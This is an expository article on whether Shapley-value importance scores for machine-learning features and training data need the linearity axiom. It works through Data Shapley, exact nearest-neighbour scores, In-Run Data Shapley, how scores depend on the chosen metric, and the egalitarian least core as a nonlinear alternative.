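# Whether importance scores for machine-learning models need to be linear

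## Importance scores as shares in a cooperative game

An importance score is a number that measures how much one ingredient of a machine-learning model contributed to a result. The ingredient may be an input feature, such as floor area in a model that predicts house prices, or a training example, one of the cases the model learned from. Developers use these scores to explain single predictions, decide which features to keep, find mislabelled data and price data for sale. Many of the scores in use are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants.

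Shapley based his division of the proceeds on a short list of properties and proved that no other division has all of them. One of these properties, linearity, requires a participant's share of the combined proceeds of two ventures to equal the sum of that participant's shares in each. Researchers disagree about whether scores for models need this property. Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia argued in 2021 that scores do not need it, and other critics have objected that Shapley values provide little information about models whose features interact.

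### From a model to a game

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players N and a rule v that gives a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning any subset of the players. The number v(S) is what the coalition's members achieve without the others, and n is the number of players in N. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, survey what researchers have treated as players: features, training examples, owners of separate datasets, models in an ensemble, and agents that learn together. Each use needs its own definition of v(S).

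Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and district. Its average prediction is 300 (in thousands of dollars), and its prediction for one house is 400. To explain the difference, let the two features be the players, and let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With no features known, v(∅) = 300. Say the expected prediction is 340 with only the area known, 320 with only the district known, and 400 with both. The area then adds 40 if it comes first and 80 if the district is already known. These amounts are its marginal contributions, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Because they are not equal, it is unclear how much credit the area should get.

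The model needs some value for the district to run, so we have to choose what "knowing only the area" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common answers: plugging in a fixed reference value, averaging over reference values drawn without regard to the known features, or averaging over the values that are likely given the known features. These choices can produce different games from the same model. Rozemberczki and colleagues define yet another game for selecting features, in which they retrain the model on the features in S and let v(S) be its goodness of fit on test data.

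The construction is simpler for training examples. The players are the examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S alone, which *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes as the usual definition. The game is a test-point game if v(S) measures performance on one test example, and a whole-test-set game if it measures performance on the entire test set.

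Theorists usually assume v(∅) = 0. In the house example this means subtracting 300 from every value. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that the subtraction loses no generality, because it leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

### The Shapley formula

A scoring rule turns a game into one score per player. The Shapley value is the scoring rule that adds players one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in v, and averages each player's credits over all n! orders. The averaging matters because a single order can be unfair. *The Shapley value*, lecture notes from LAMSADE, a computer-science laboratory in Paris, illustrates this with a group of people who buy together to get a volume discount, where the early buyers bear the set-up cost and the late ones benefit from the number who have already joined.

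In the house example there are two orders. The area adds 40 in one and 80 in the other, so its score is 60. The district adds 60 and 20, so its score is 40. The two scores sum to 100, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the average.

Many orders put the same players ahead of player i, and grouping them gives the formula in its other common form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

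The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product of these two counts by n! gives the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order.

Calculating the exact value requires v for all 2ⁿ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. When the players are training examples, each coalition can require training another model. Practitioners therefore estimate the average from a random sample of orders, which doesn't change the properties of the exact value.

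### Three training points and two test points

A small example with three training points (1, 2 and 3) and two test points (A and B) illustrates linearity. The trained model classifies A correctly if and only if point 1 is in the training set, and B correctly if and only if points 1 and 2 are both in it. Point 3 affects neither result. Each test point defines a game, which assigns each of the eight possible training sets a value of 1 if the model trained on that set classifies the test point correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the two games gives, for each training set, the number of test points classified correctly.

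| Training set S | v_A(S) | v_B(S) | v_A(S) + v_B(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the game for A, point 1 raises the value from 0 to 1 whenever it enters, and no other point changes the value, so the Shapley scores are (1, 0, 0). In the game for B, whichever of points 1 and 2 enters later raises the value from 0 to 1. Each is the later one in half of the orders, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0).

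The last column can also be treated as a game by itself. In three of the six orders, point 1 enters before point 2. Point 1 then adds 1 by getting A right, and point 2 adds 1 by completing the pair that B requires. In the other three orders, point 2 enters first and adds nothing, and point 1 then adds 2. Point 1 averages (3 · 1 + 3 · 2)/6 = 3/2, point 2 averages 3/6 = 1/2, and point 3 gets 0. The scores (3/2, 1/2, 0) are the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

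If we measure accuracy as a fraction of the test set, each value of v is half the one in the last column, and the scores also halve, to (3/4, 1/4, 0).

### The four properties

Efficiency means the scores add up to the value of the full set of players: Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N). In the example, the scores 3/2, 1/2 and 0 add up to 2, the number of test points the model gets right when trained on all its data. Researchers who study explanations of single predictions often call this property "completeness" or "local accuracy".

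Symmetry means that players who contribute equally get equal scores. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Points 1 and 2 satisfy this condition in the game for B but not in the game for A.

A null player i never changes the value of a coalition by joining it, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i. The null-player property requires φᵢ(v) = 0 for every such player, including point 3.

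Linearity requires that for any two games v and w on the same players and any two numbers α and β,

φ(αv + βw) = αφ(v) + βφ(w).

The unweighted case, φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w), is usually called "additivity", but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* calls it "linearity". Some authors list only three properties because they build efficiency into the definition of a scoring rule.

One can check efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property from a single game and its scores, but linearity relates the scores in one game to the scores in others. What the games represent depends on the application. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020), the two games represent two tasks, so a training example's value for both tasks together is the sum of its values for each. In *Local Shapley* (2026), each game belongs to a single test point, and the property appears as linearity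 in v_t, the game for test point t.

Rozemberczki and colleagues offer another reading of linearity, in which the features are players and the scores on two pooled datasets equal the scores on the first plus the scores on the second. This holds if the payoff on the pooled data is the sum of the two payoffs, as it is when the same fitted models are evaluated on both datasets and v totals their performance over all cases. If v is an average, the two sets of scores must be weighted in proportion to the size of each dataset. If someone refits the models on the pooled data, the pooled game is generally not a weighted sum of the other two, so linearity can't be used to derive its scores from theirs.

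### A linear rule, an additive game, an additive model

In this literature, "linear" and "additive" describe properties of three different objects, and confusing these properties leads to errors in arguments about the Shapley value.

A scoring rule is linear if it obeys the equation above. The Shapley value is linear on every game, however the players interact. In the game for B, neither player 1 nor player 2 achieves anything alone, so all the value comes from their interaction, but the scores for B still add exactly to those for A.

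A game is additive if each player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition the player joins. Then v(S) is v(∅) plus the fixed contributions of the members of S. The game for A is additive, with contributions 1, 0 and 0. The game for B is not, because point 2 adds 0 to the empty set but 1 to {1}.

A model is additive if its output is a sum of functions of single features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) work out the simplest case, a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d with statistically independent features, where v(S) is the expected prediction given the features in S. Known features enter v(S) with their actual values and unknown ones with their averages. When feature i joins S, only its own term changes, from βᵢE[Xᵢ] to βᵢxᵢ, where E[Xᵢ] is the feature's average. Its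 marginal contribution is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) whatever S is, so the additive model gives an additive game, and the feature's Shapley score equals this contribution.

This result depends on the features being independent. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where the two features average zero and always equal each other, and the input is (1, 1). Knowing one feature reveals the other, so the expected prediction is 2 given the first, 2 given the second and 2 given both. Whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the game is not additive even though the model is. If one instead replaces an unknown feature with its average and ignores the correlation, each feature always adds 1 and the game is additive again.

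The expected-prediction games of any two models sum to the game of the summed model, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Kumar and colleagues observe this and find it reasonable "when the models are additive in the first place", but the identity doesn't require additive models. A linear rule will therefore score an average of two neural networks by averaging their scores, even if the networks contain interactions. This does not establish whether the scores are informative about such networks.

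The phrase "additive feature attribution" adds to the confusion. Sarpong and Commey trace it to Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who used it for methods whose scores fit the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. This g is an additive game used in place of the real one. In the running example, the Shapley scores for B give an additive game with the value 1/2 on {1}, where the true value is 0, and the correct value 1 on {1, 2}. Any list of scores can be put in this form, including one from a nonlinear rule. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes a rule that violates linearity and yields an additive game that approximates the true one.

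### Why only one rule has all four properties

For each of the four properties, some rule violates it but satisfies the other three. The table applies four such rules and the Shapley value to the running example.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Both test points | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (3/2, 1/2, 0) | none |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | efficiency |
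| Credits from the single order 1, 2, 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | symmetry |
| CIS value | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) | null player |
| Equal split among players who are not null | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | linearity |

Leave-one-out scores a player by the drop in v when that player alone leaves the full set. On B it gives out 2 units of credit for 1 correct answer, because removing either point makes the answer wrong. Many other rules also lack efficiency. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* mentions the semivalues, a family of rules that keep linearity, symmetry and the null-player property but differ in how much weight they give to coalitions of each size. Some methods for valuing training data use semivalues to get steadier estimates.

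The CIS value gives every player what that player achieves alone and splits the remainder equally. *Characterizing the ELS Values* (2025) studies the family of efficient, linear and symmetric rules, which includes both the CIS value and the Shapley value. The CIS value has a defect here because, as the table shows, it gives point 3 a third of the credit for B even though point 3 never matters.

The equal split comes from Kumar and colleagues, who use it to show what is possible without linearity. It gives null players nothing and divides v(N) equally among the other players. It agrees with the Shapley value on A and B separately. On the whole test set, it gives points 1 and 2 the same score, although point 1 alone is enough for the model to get A right and point 2 is useless without point 1.

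In every row but the last, the scores for both test points together are the sum of the scores for A and for B. Leave-one-out scores also add up this way, so wanting to add scores is not by itself a reason to use the Shapley value.

The proof that only the Shapley value has all four properties uses unanimity games. For any nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has the value 1 on every coalition that contains all of T and 0 on every other. The game for A is the unanimity game with T = {1}, and the game for B is the one with T = {1, 2}.

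In a unanimity game on a set of players T, multiplied by a number α, a player outside T never changes the value and so gets 0. The players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their scores equal. Efficiency makes the scores add up to α, so each player in T gets α/|T|. The argument so far has not used linearity.

Next, every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. Such a game is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty coalition, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, so it is enough to show that the unanimity games are linearly independent. Suppose some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, were zero on every coalition. Let T₀ be a smallest coalition whose weight is not zero. Every other term of the sum vanishes on T₀, so the sum there equals the weight of T₀, which contradicts the assumption that the sum is zero on every coalition.

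The weights can be negative. Let player 1 be a good training example and player 2 a mislabelled one that ruins the model, so that v({1}) = 1 while v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 0. This game is u_{1} − u_{1,2}. The scores on the two pieces are (1, 0) and (−1/2, −1/2), which add up to (1/2, −1/2). Averaging over the two orders of entry gives the same result.

The proof uses linearity only in that final addition. The scores on the pieces are already fixed, and linearity requires the scores for their sum to be the sum of those scores, so the scores for every game are uniquely determined. Additivity alone is enough because the earlier step covers every multiple α, as the full proof in the LAMSADE notes shows. The formula shows directly that the Shapley value has all four properties.

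The proof requires linearity to hold for every game on the players, including unanimity games with negative weights that a learning algorithm may never have produced. Someone who only wants the scores for A and B to add up needs a much weaker assumption.

### Adding scores up and choosing a rule

The dispute over linearity therefore contains two questions, and an answer to one does not decide the other.

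One question is whether linearity is needed to add scores up. This matters most for Data Shapley, the best-known method for valuing training examples, because its score for a whole test set can be the sum of its scores for single test points. Yan and Procaccia replied that one can define the game on the whole test set from the start, so that no scores need to be added. They proposed a nonlinear rule for that game, the egalitarian least core, which according to *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) has all the Shapley properties except linearity.

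The other question is whether linearity is needed to choose the scoring rule. Linearity is a premise in the case for the Shapley value, so it needs its own support. The LAMSADE notes provide that support in some settings. If v is an expected payoff over several states of the world, it makes sense to add up the values of the states, and accuracy on a test set has this form if each test point counts as a state. But if v and w are arbitrary games, according to the notes, additivity implies that the two do not interact, while the combined game may lead to behaviour unrelated to that in either. Kumar and colleagues call the sum of two games "not especially meaningful" and cite the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who describe the property as "mathematically convenient". *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) adds a behavioural study in which people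 who divided payments violated both additivity and the null-player property. This is weak evidence against linearity in particular, because few people would give up the null-player property on the same grounds, and how people split money does not settle how one should score a model.

A reader who rejects linearity as a premise may still end up with a linear rule. The LAMSADE notes cite Peyton Young and Roger Myerson, who each derived the Shapley value from conditions that do not involve sums of games. With either derivation, a player's score in the sum of two games is still the sum of the player's scores in each.

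## Data Shapley: one game per test point, added up

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduce Data Shapley with the problem of how much to pay each of a thousand patients for their medical history. A small neural network learns from these histories to predict heart disease, and its accuracy on a separate group of patients is the performance measure. Each payment depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other patients' data, so a record has no fixed price across uses.

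### The argument from test points

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for an equitable score. The first two are the null-player property and symmetry, and the third is additivity.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the third condition by how developers usually measure performance. The loss lₖ measures how wrong a model is on test point k, for instance 1 for a misclassification and 0 for a correct answer. Developers add up the losses over the test set and negate the total, so that a higher score, V = −Σₖ lₖ, means better performance. Each test point k then has its own game, Vₖ = −lₖ, and φᵢ(Vₖ) is the value of example i for predicting that point. They expect the value of example i for predicting two test points together to be the sum of its values for each, φᵢ(V₁) + φᵢ(V₂).

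The two games add up by arithmetic, but whether the scores should add up too is a judgement. Adding the scores seems natural if each test point stands for a customer who pays separately for a correct prediction, because the data owners could then divide each payment as it came in. If a buyer pays one price for the finished model, there are no separate payments to divide, so the owners have less reason to want a rule whose scores add up over test points.

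Adding the third condition to the other two doesn't single out the Shapley value, because leave-one-out and every other semivalue also meet all three. Ghorbani and Zou state that any score with these properties must be the Shapley value multiplied by a constant, and they reject leave-one-out for failing the conditions, but their list omits efficiency, which would exclude the other semivalues. Including efficiency makes their claim true without changing any scores, but the argument from test points supports every semivalue equally.

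### An algorithm that scores the whole test set at once

Ghorbani and Zou's main algorithm, Truncated Monte Carlo, shuffles the training examples and trains a model on the first example, then on the first two, and so on. After each addition, it measures V on the whole test set and credits the new example with the change, so it never adds up scores for test points. Once V comes within a set tolerance of its value for the full training set, the algorithm stops training and gives the remaining examples in that shuffle zero credit. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages each example's credits. Any function that turns a model into a number can serve as V.

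A developer could get scores for single test points from the same models by recording which test points each model gets right. Without early stopping, these scores would add up exactly to the whole-test-set scores from the same shuffles, since every change in V is the sum of the changes in the Vₖ. The totals may differ when runs stop early, because V can come close to its final value while gains on some test points offset losses on others, and separate runs for each test point would stop at different places.

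So the method works just as well for someone who isn't interested in individual test points. This lets Yan and Procaccia reply that one can define the game on the whole test set.

### Nearest neighbours: an exact score for one test point

Addition matters much more for nearest-neighbour models. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case using the labels of the K training points closest to it. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to compute exact Shapley values for this classifier without evaluating all 2ᴺ coalitions of N training points.

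Their game for one test point sets v(S) to the number of correct labels among the K nearest members of S, divided by K. If S has fewer than K members, all of them count, but the divisor stays K. Number the training points from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if point i has the test point's label and 0 if it doesn't. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, give the recursion in this form:

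φ_N = c_N / max(K, N)

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / K] · [min(K, i) / i]

The calculation starts with the farthest point and works inwards. The second line comes from comparing point i with its neighbour i + 1. Swapping one for the other in a coalition changes the coalition's value only if their labels differ and the coalition contains fewer than K of the i − 1 points nearer to the test point than either. When players join in random order, the second condition holds with probability min(K, i)/i.

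Suppose a classifier with K = 1 distinguishes cats from dogs by a single measurement. The training points are P, a cat at 0; Q, a dog at 1; and R, a cat at 2. Test point T₁ is a cat at 0.2, so P is nearest, followed by Q and then R. R has the same label as T₁ and gets 1/3. Q has a different label and gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. P has the same label as T₁ and gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The three scores add up to 1 because the classifier labels T₁ correctly when it uses all three training points. Q's score is negative because adding Q when only R is present changes the prediction from correct to incorrect.

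Test point T₂ is a dog at 1.1. The order of distance is now Q, R, P, and the recursion gives everything to Q.

| Training point | T₁ | T₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (cat, at 0) | 5/6 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Q (dog, at 1) | −1/6 | 1 | 5/12 |
| R (cat, at 2) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

By linearity, the last column contains the exact Shapley values for accuracy on the two test points together. Linearity makes this exact calculation practical, because the recursion cannot compute these values directly. It needs a single ordering of the training points by distance, and each test point has its own.

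Sorting the N training points takes most of the time, about N log N operations per test point, and the total grows in proportion to the number of test points. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million training points and found the exact algorithm up to a thousand times faster than random sampling. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) describes an experiment in which scoring 1.5 million images took a few seconds per test image on a single processor, and the test images can be divided among several processors. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), the method has become popular in data valuation because it is fast.

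The scores are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Many users want to value data for a neural network and substitute nearest neighbours because it takes less computation, but it is unclear how closely the two sets of scores match. The calculation uses linearity as a known property of the Shapley value, so a programmer can rely on it without believing that fairness requires it.

### Adding over the steps of training

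*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) adds up scores over training steps as well as test points. Ordinary Data Shapley requires training a new model for every coalition it evaluates, which is infeasible for a large language model. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, computes scores during a single training run.

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on that example fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance against the sum of these gradients. The learning rate η sets the length of the move.

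Wang and colleagues define one game per training step. In the game for step t, v_t(S) is the change in the loss on a chosen validation point (called a test point so far) that the step would cause if only the examples in S contributed to it. Examples outside the batch are null players. The game for the whole run is the sum of these games, so by linearity an example's score for the run is the sum of its scores for the steps.

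Because each step is small, a linear approximation predicts its effect well. If a fall in loss counts as positive, the approximate game is

v_t(S) ≈ η Σ_{z ∈ S} g_val · g_z

where g_val is the gradient for the validation point and g_z the gradient for training example z. The product g_val · g_z is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the validation point. This game is additive, so the score of z at step t is its own term in the sum. With η = 0.1, an example that appears in two batches and has products of 3 and −1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the run.

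A second-order version adds a term for interactions between examples in the batch, which lowers an example's score if the batch contains near-copies of it. In tests on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the first-order approximation was generally off by less than 10% and the second-order one by less than 4%.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would still be slow. In a linear layer, though, each gradient is the product of two vectors that training already computes, so multiplying two gradients together takes only two short multiplications. Wang and colleagues report that with this method the first-order version takes about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation. They tested only the smallest GPT-2 model, which took about four days to train on one processor, so the method's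 performance on current models is unknown from these results.

Scores for single steps also show when an example was useful. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages helped in the first few steps, were harmful for a while, and then made almost no difference. Scores for the whole run can identify bad data. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores, and a model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

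The first-order version depends very little on linearity. A sum of additive games is additive, so each example's marginal contribution to the whole-run game is the same for every coalition, and leave-one-out applied to that game would give the same scores. In the second-order version the examples interact, and linearity lets Wang and colleagues solve each step separately.

In both versions, the whole-run game is a sum by definition. Every v_t starts from the parameters reached by step t when training on all the data. So for a smaller coalition S, v(S) is not the performance of a model trained on S alone, and linearity can't turn In-Run scores into ordinary Data Shapley scores.

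### Changing the test set afterwards

When scores add up, a new test point can be included without recomputing the scores for the old ones. Suppose a third test point, T₃, a cat at 1.8, is added to the cats-and-dogs example. Its scores are 1/3 for P, −1/6 for Q and 5/6 for R, so the averages over all three test points become 7/18, 2/9 and 7/18. Changing the weights of test points doesn't require recomputing their scores either. If dogs matter twice as much as cats, the weighted averages over T₁ and T₂ are 5/18, 11/18 and 1/9. Jia and colleagues mention document retrieval as an application in which test points arrive one after another and the values have to accumulate.

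*Data Shapley* justifies additivity mainly with the case of one model that has several applications, each with its own performance measure. Two companies that use the same model could each score the data on their own test set and share only the scores.

The same reasoning applies to mixtures of test points. Jia describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which the test set contained a growing share of adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. As that share grew, the average value of adversarial training examples rose and that of ordinary ones fell. If performance is an average over the test set and the two kinds of test image come from fixed pools, linearity implies that each training example's value changes in a straight line as the adversarial share grows. Its values on the all-ordinary and all-adversarial test sets therefore determine its value for any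 mixture.

This has practical limits. A developer who has stored only the scores for the whole test set can't reweight its parts. In-Run Data Shapley needs either its validation data before training starts or copies of the model saved during training. And a developer who has kept the models trained on the various coalitions can update a nonlinear rule's scores for a new test point without any new training, by running those models on the point and recomputing the scores.

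### Settling before or after the draw

Another argument for linearity starts from uncertainty about the test point. Suppose the owners of P, Q and R know that their model will face one case, which is T₁ or T₂ with equal probability. They can divide the expected payoff now, or wait for the draw and divide the actual payoff. If test point t has probability p_t and game v_t, linearity gives

φ(Σ_t p_t v_t) = Σ_t p_t φ(v_t)

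The left side is the score in the expected game and the right side is the expected score. If they settle now, P, Q and R get 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. If they wait, they get either 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, or 0, 1 and 0. These two outcomes average to the same amounts they would get by settling now.

A nonlinear rule can make the timing matter. One such rule splits the value equally among the players who are not null. In the game for T₁, each of the three points changes the outcome for some coalition, so each gets 1/3. In the game for T₂, only Q does, so Q gets 1. If the owners wait, the expected shares are 1/6 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/6 for R. If they settle early, each gets 1/3, because no player is null in the expected game. Q's owner would therefore insist on waiting, against the wishes of the other two.

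This argument comes from game theory. The LAMSADE notes use a version of it to justify additivity, based on expected payoffs over uncertain states of the world. Borkotokey, Goala and Kumar (2023), in *The Expected Shapley value on a class of probabilistic games*, study a related problem in which coalitions form with known probabilities and the players must divide the expected worth before they learn which state has occurred. They derive their solution, the Expected Shapley value, from extensions of Shapley's axioms.

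Requiring that timing never matters, for any pair of games and any probabilities, comes close to requiring linearity. Suppose we mix any game u half and half with the game that is zero everywhere, in which every player is null and gets 0. The requirement then gives φ(u/2) = φ(u)/2. If u = v + w, then φ(v + w) is twice the score for an even mixture of v and w. The requirement also makes that score the average of φ(v) and φ(w), so φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w). Someone who accepts the requirement in this general form therefore has a reason for additivity other than convenience.

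The requirement assumes that only expected payments matter. Q's owner can take 5/12 for certain or an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1/6, and a cautious owner would prefer the certain sum. The argument also needs a draw, because it compares payments set before the draw with payments set after it. If the owners have agreed to settle by performance on a fixed test set that everyone can see, there is no draw. The argument is more convincing when the test set is a sample that stands for future cases, which is how developers usually think of it.

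### Metrics that are not sums over test points

All of these uses require performance to be a sum or an average over test points. Accuracy and the usual losses have that form, but other common metrics do not. F1, which developers often use when one class is rare, is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of positive cases the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positive cases it misses. Suppose a test set contains two positive cases, and a model finds one of them and raises no false alarms. Its F1 is 2/3. On the two cases taken separately, F1 is 1 and 0, with an average of 1/2. The game for the whole test set is not the average of the test-point games, so linearity can't derive its scores from theirs. The Shapley value of the F1 game still exists, and Truncated Monte Carlo can estimate it, because that algorithm evaluates the whole test set anyway.

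The area under the ROC curve is less clear-cut. It equals the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative test case, in which the model gives the positive case the higher score (a tie counts as half). The area is undefined for a single test case, so there are no test-point games to add. But each pair defines a game, and linearity applies to the sum of these games when the test set is fixed.

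In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) approximate ratios such as F1 with linear functions so that they can use linearity. Let λ be the share of test cases that are positive and that the model labels positive, γ the share that it labels positive, and π the share that are positive. Accuracy is exactly 1 − π − γ + 2λ, so its Shapley scores are 2φ(λ) − φ(γ). F1 is 2λ/(π + γ), which they replace with a first-order approximation around λ = γ = 0. The result is 2λ/π, which ignores false alarms. For a perfect classifier it gives 2, although the true F1 is 1. Tamine and colleagues need only the ranking of the training examples, which doesn't depend on the overall scale. They report checking the approximation on data, but linearity itself cannot show that the approximation is good.

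### Scores depend on the choice of metric

Developers often have several defensible metrics and no decisive reason to prefer one. Tamine and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by scoring small training sets from eight public datasets, once with accuracy as v and once with F1. They compared the two rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also used the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight, so that medium-sized coalitions dominate because they are the most numerous. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

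| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the Credit dataset, examples that the Shapley value ranks high under accuracy tend to rank low under F1. The Banzhaf value, which is also linear, mostly keeps its order on Credit but is less stable than the Shapley value on the Pol dataset. Linearity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a ranking is stable when the metric changes.

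A developer has to choose more than the metric. Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that the learning task determines how to train on the full dataset but often not on a handful of examples. For instance, ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley value requires v(S) for coalitions of every size. They varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, this changed the median individual's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times the average.

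The cats-and-dogs example has the same weakness, because it gave an empty training set a value of 0. Wang and Jia consider it more natural to use the accuracy of a random guess, which is 1/2 for two classes. This changes the average scores of P, Q and R from 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 to 1/4, 1/4 and 0, even though every trained model makes the same predictions as before. Wang and Jia's version, which also changes the divisor for coalitions smaller than K, was better at finding mislabelled examples on most of the datasets they tried.

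Linearity determines how scores respond to some of these choices. Multiplying v by a positive constant does not change the ranking, and a weighted mixture of two metrics gives the same mixture of their scores. Linearity provides no such guarantee for other transformations, even those that rank all models identically. For example, a fall in mean squared error from 100 to 25 is three times as large as a fall from 25 to 0, but after taking square roots both are falls of 5. Switching between the two measures can therefore change which training examples rank highest. A nonlinear scoring rule would also depend on v, since it too takes the game as its input.

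Linearity can even make the scores easier to manipulate. Diehl and Wilson consider a metric called net benefit, T − wF, where T is the rate of true positives, F is the rate of false positives and w is the weight given to a false alarm. By linearity, an example's score is φ(T) − wφ(F), so someone who wants to favour a group of contributors needs to compute only these two sets of scores. The group's total is a straight line in w, so it is highest at one end of whatever range of weights looks reasonable. An honest evaluator can use the same two sets of scores to publish how much each payout changes over that range. Tamine and colleagues propose a similar check for rankings, measuring how far the weights on two metrics can shift before a given number of pairs of training examples swap order.

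## The least core: one game for the whole test set

According to *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021), the usual argument for linearity is that the scores from games for individual test points should add up to the score for the entire test set. Yan and Procaccia answer that one can define the value of a coalition as accuracy on the entire test set "in the very beginning". Scores then don't have to be added across test points, so they don't need to be linear for this purpose.

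This is enough to answer someone who wants only one score per training example for the whole test set, since any scoring rule can take that game as its input. A milder version appears in notes from a course Procaccia taught at Harvard. In *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) find additivity harder to argue for than symmetry or the null-player property, and think a reasonable rule could lack it.

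With the Shapley value, the scores for single test points always agree with the score for the whole set. With other rules, such as the egalitarian least core that Yan and Procaccia propose, whether they agree depends on the rule.

### The linear program

Let x be an allocation that gives player i the amount xᵢ, and let x(S) be the total for the members of S. The core is the set of efficient allocations with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so that no group gets less than it could earn by itself. Some games have an empty core. Acharya and de Raaij give an example with three players, where any two can earn 1 and all three together also earn 1. Each pair would need at least 1, so the three pair totals would sum to at least 3. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the pair totals sum to twice the amount allocated, which is only 2.

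The least core allows every coalition the same shortfall e and makes e as small as possible:

minimise e

subject to x(N) = v(N)

and x(S) + e ≥ v(S) for every S ⊆ N

In the three-player example, adding the constraints for the three pairs gives 2 + 3e ≥ 3, so the smallest e is 1/3 and each player gets 1/3. Yan and Procaccia describe the smallest e as the subsidy each coalition would need for the allocation to be stable. The constraint for the empty coalition prevents e from falling below zero.

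Several allocations can solve this program. The egalitarian least core is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is unique because the solutions form a convex set.

Yan and Procaccia state that this rule has all the Shapley properties except linearity, and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* proves this. Efficiency holds because it is one of the constraints. For symmetry, suppose two interchangeable players got different amounts. Swapping their amounts would give another solution, and averaging the two solutions would give one with a smaller sum of squares. This contradicts the rule's choice of the solution with the smallest sum.

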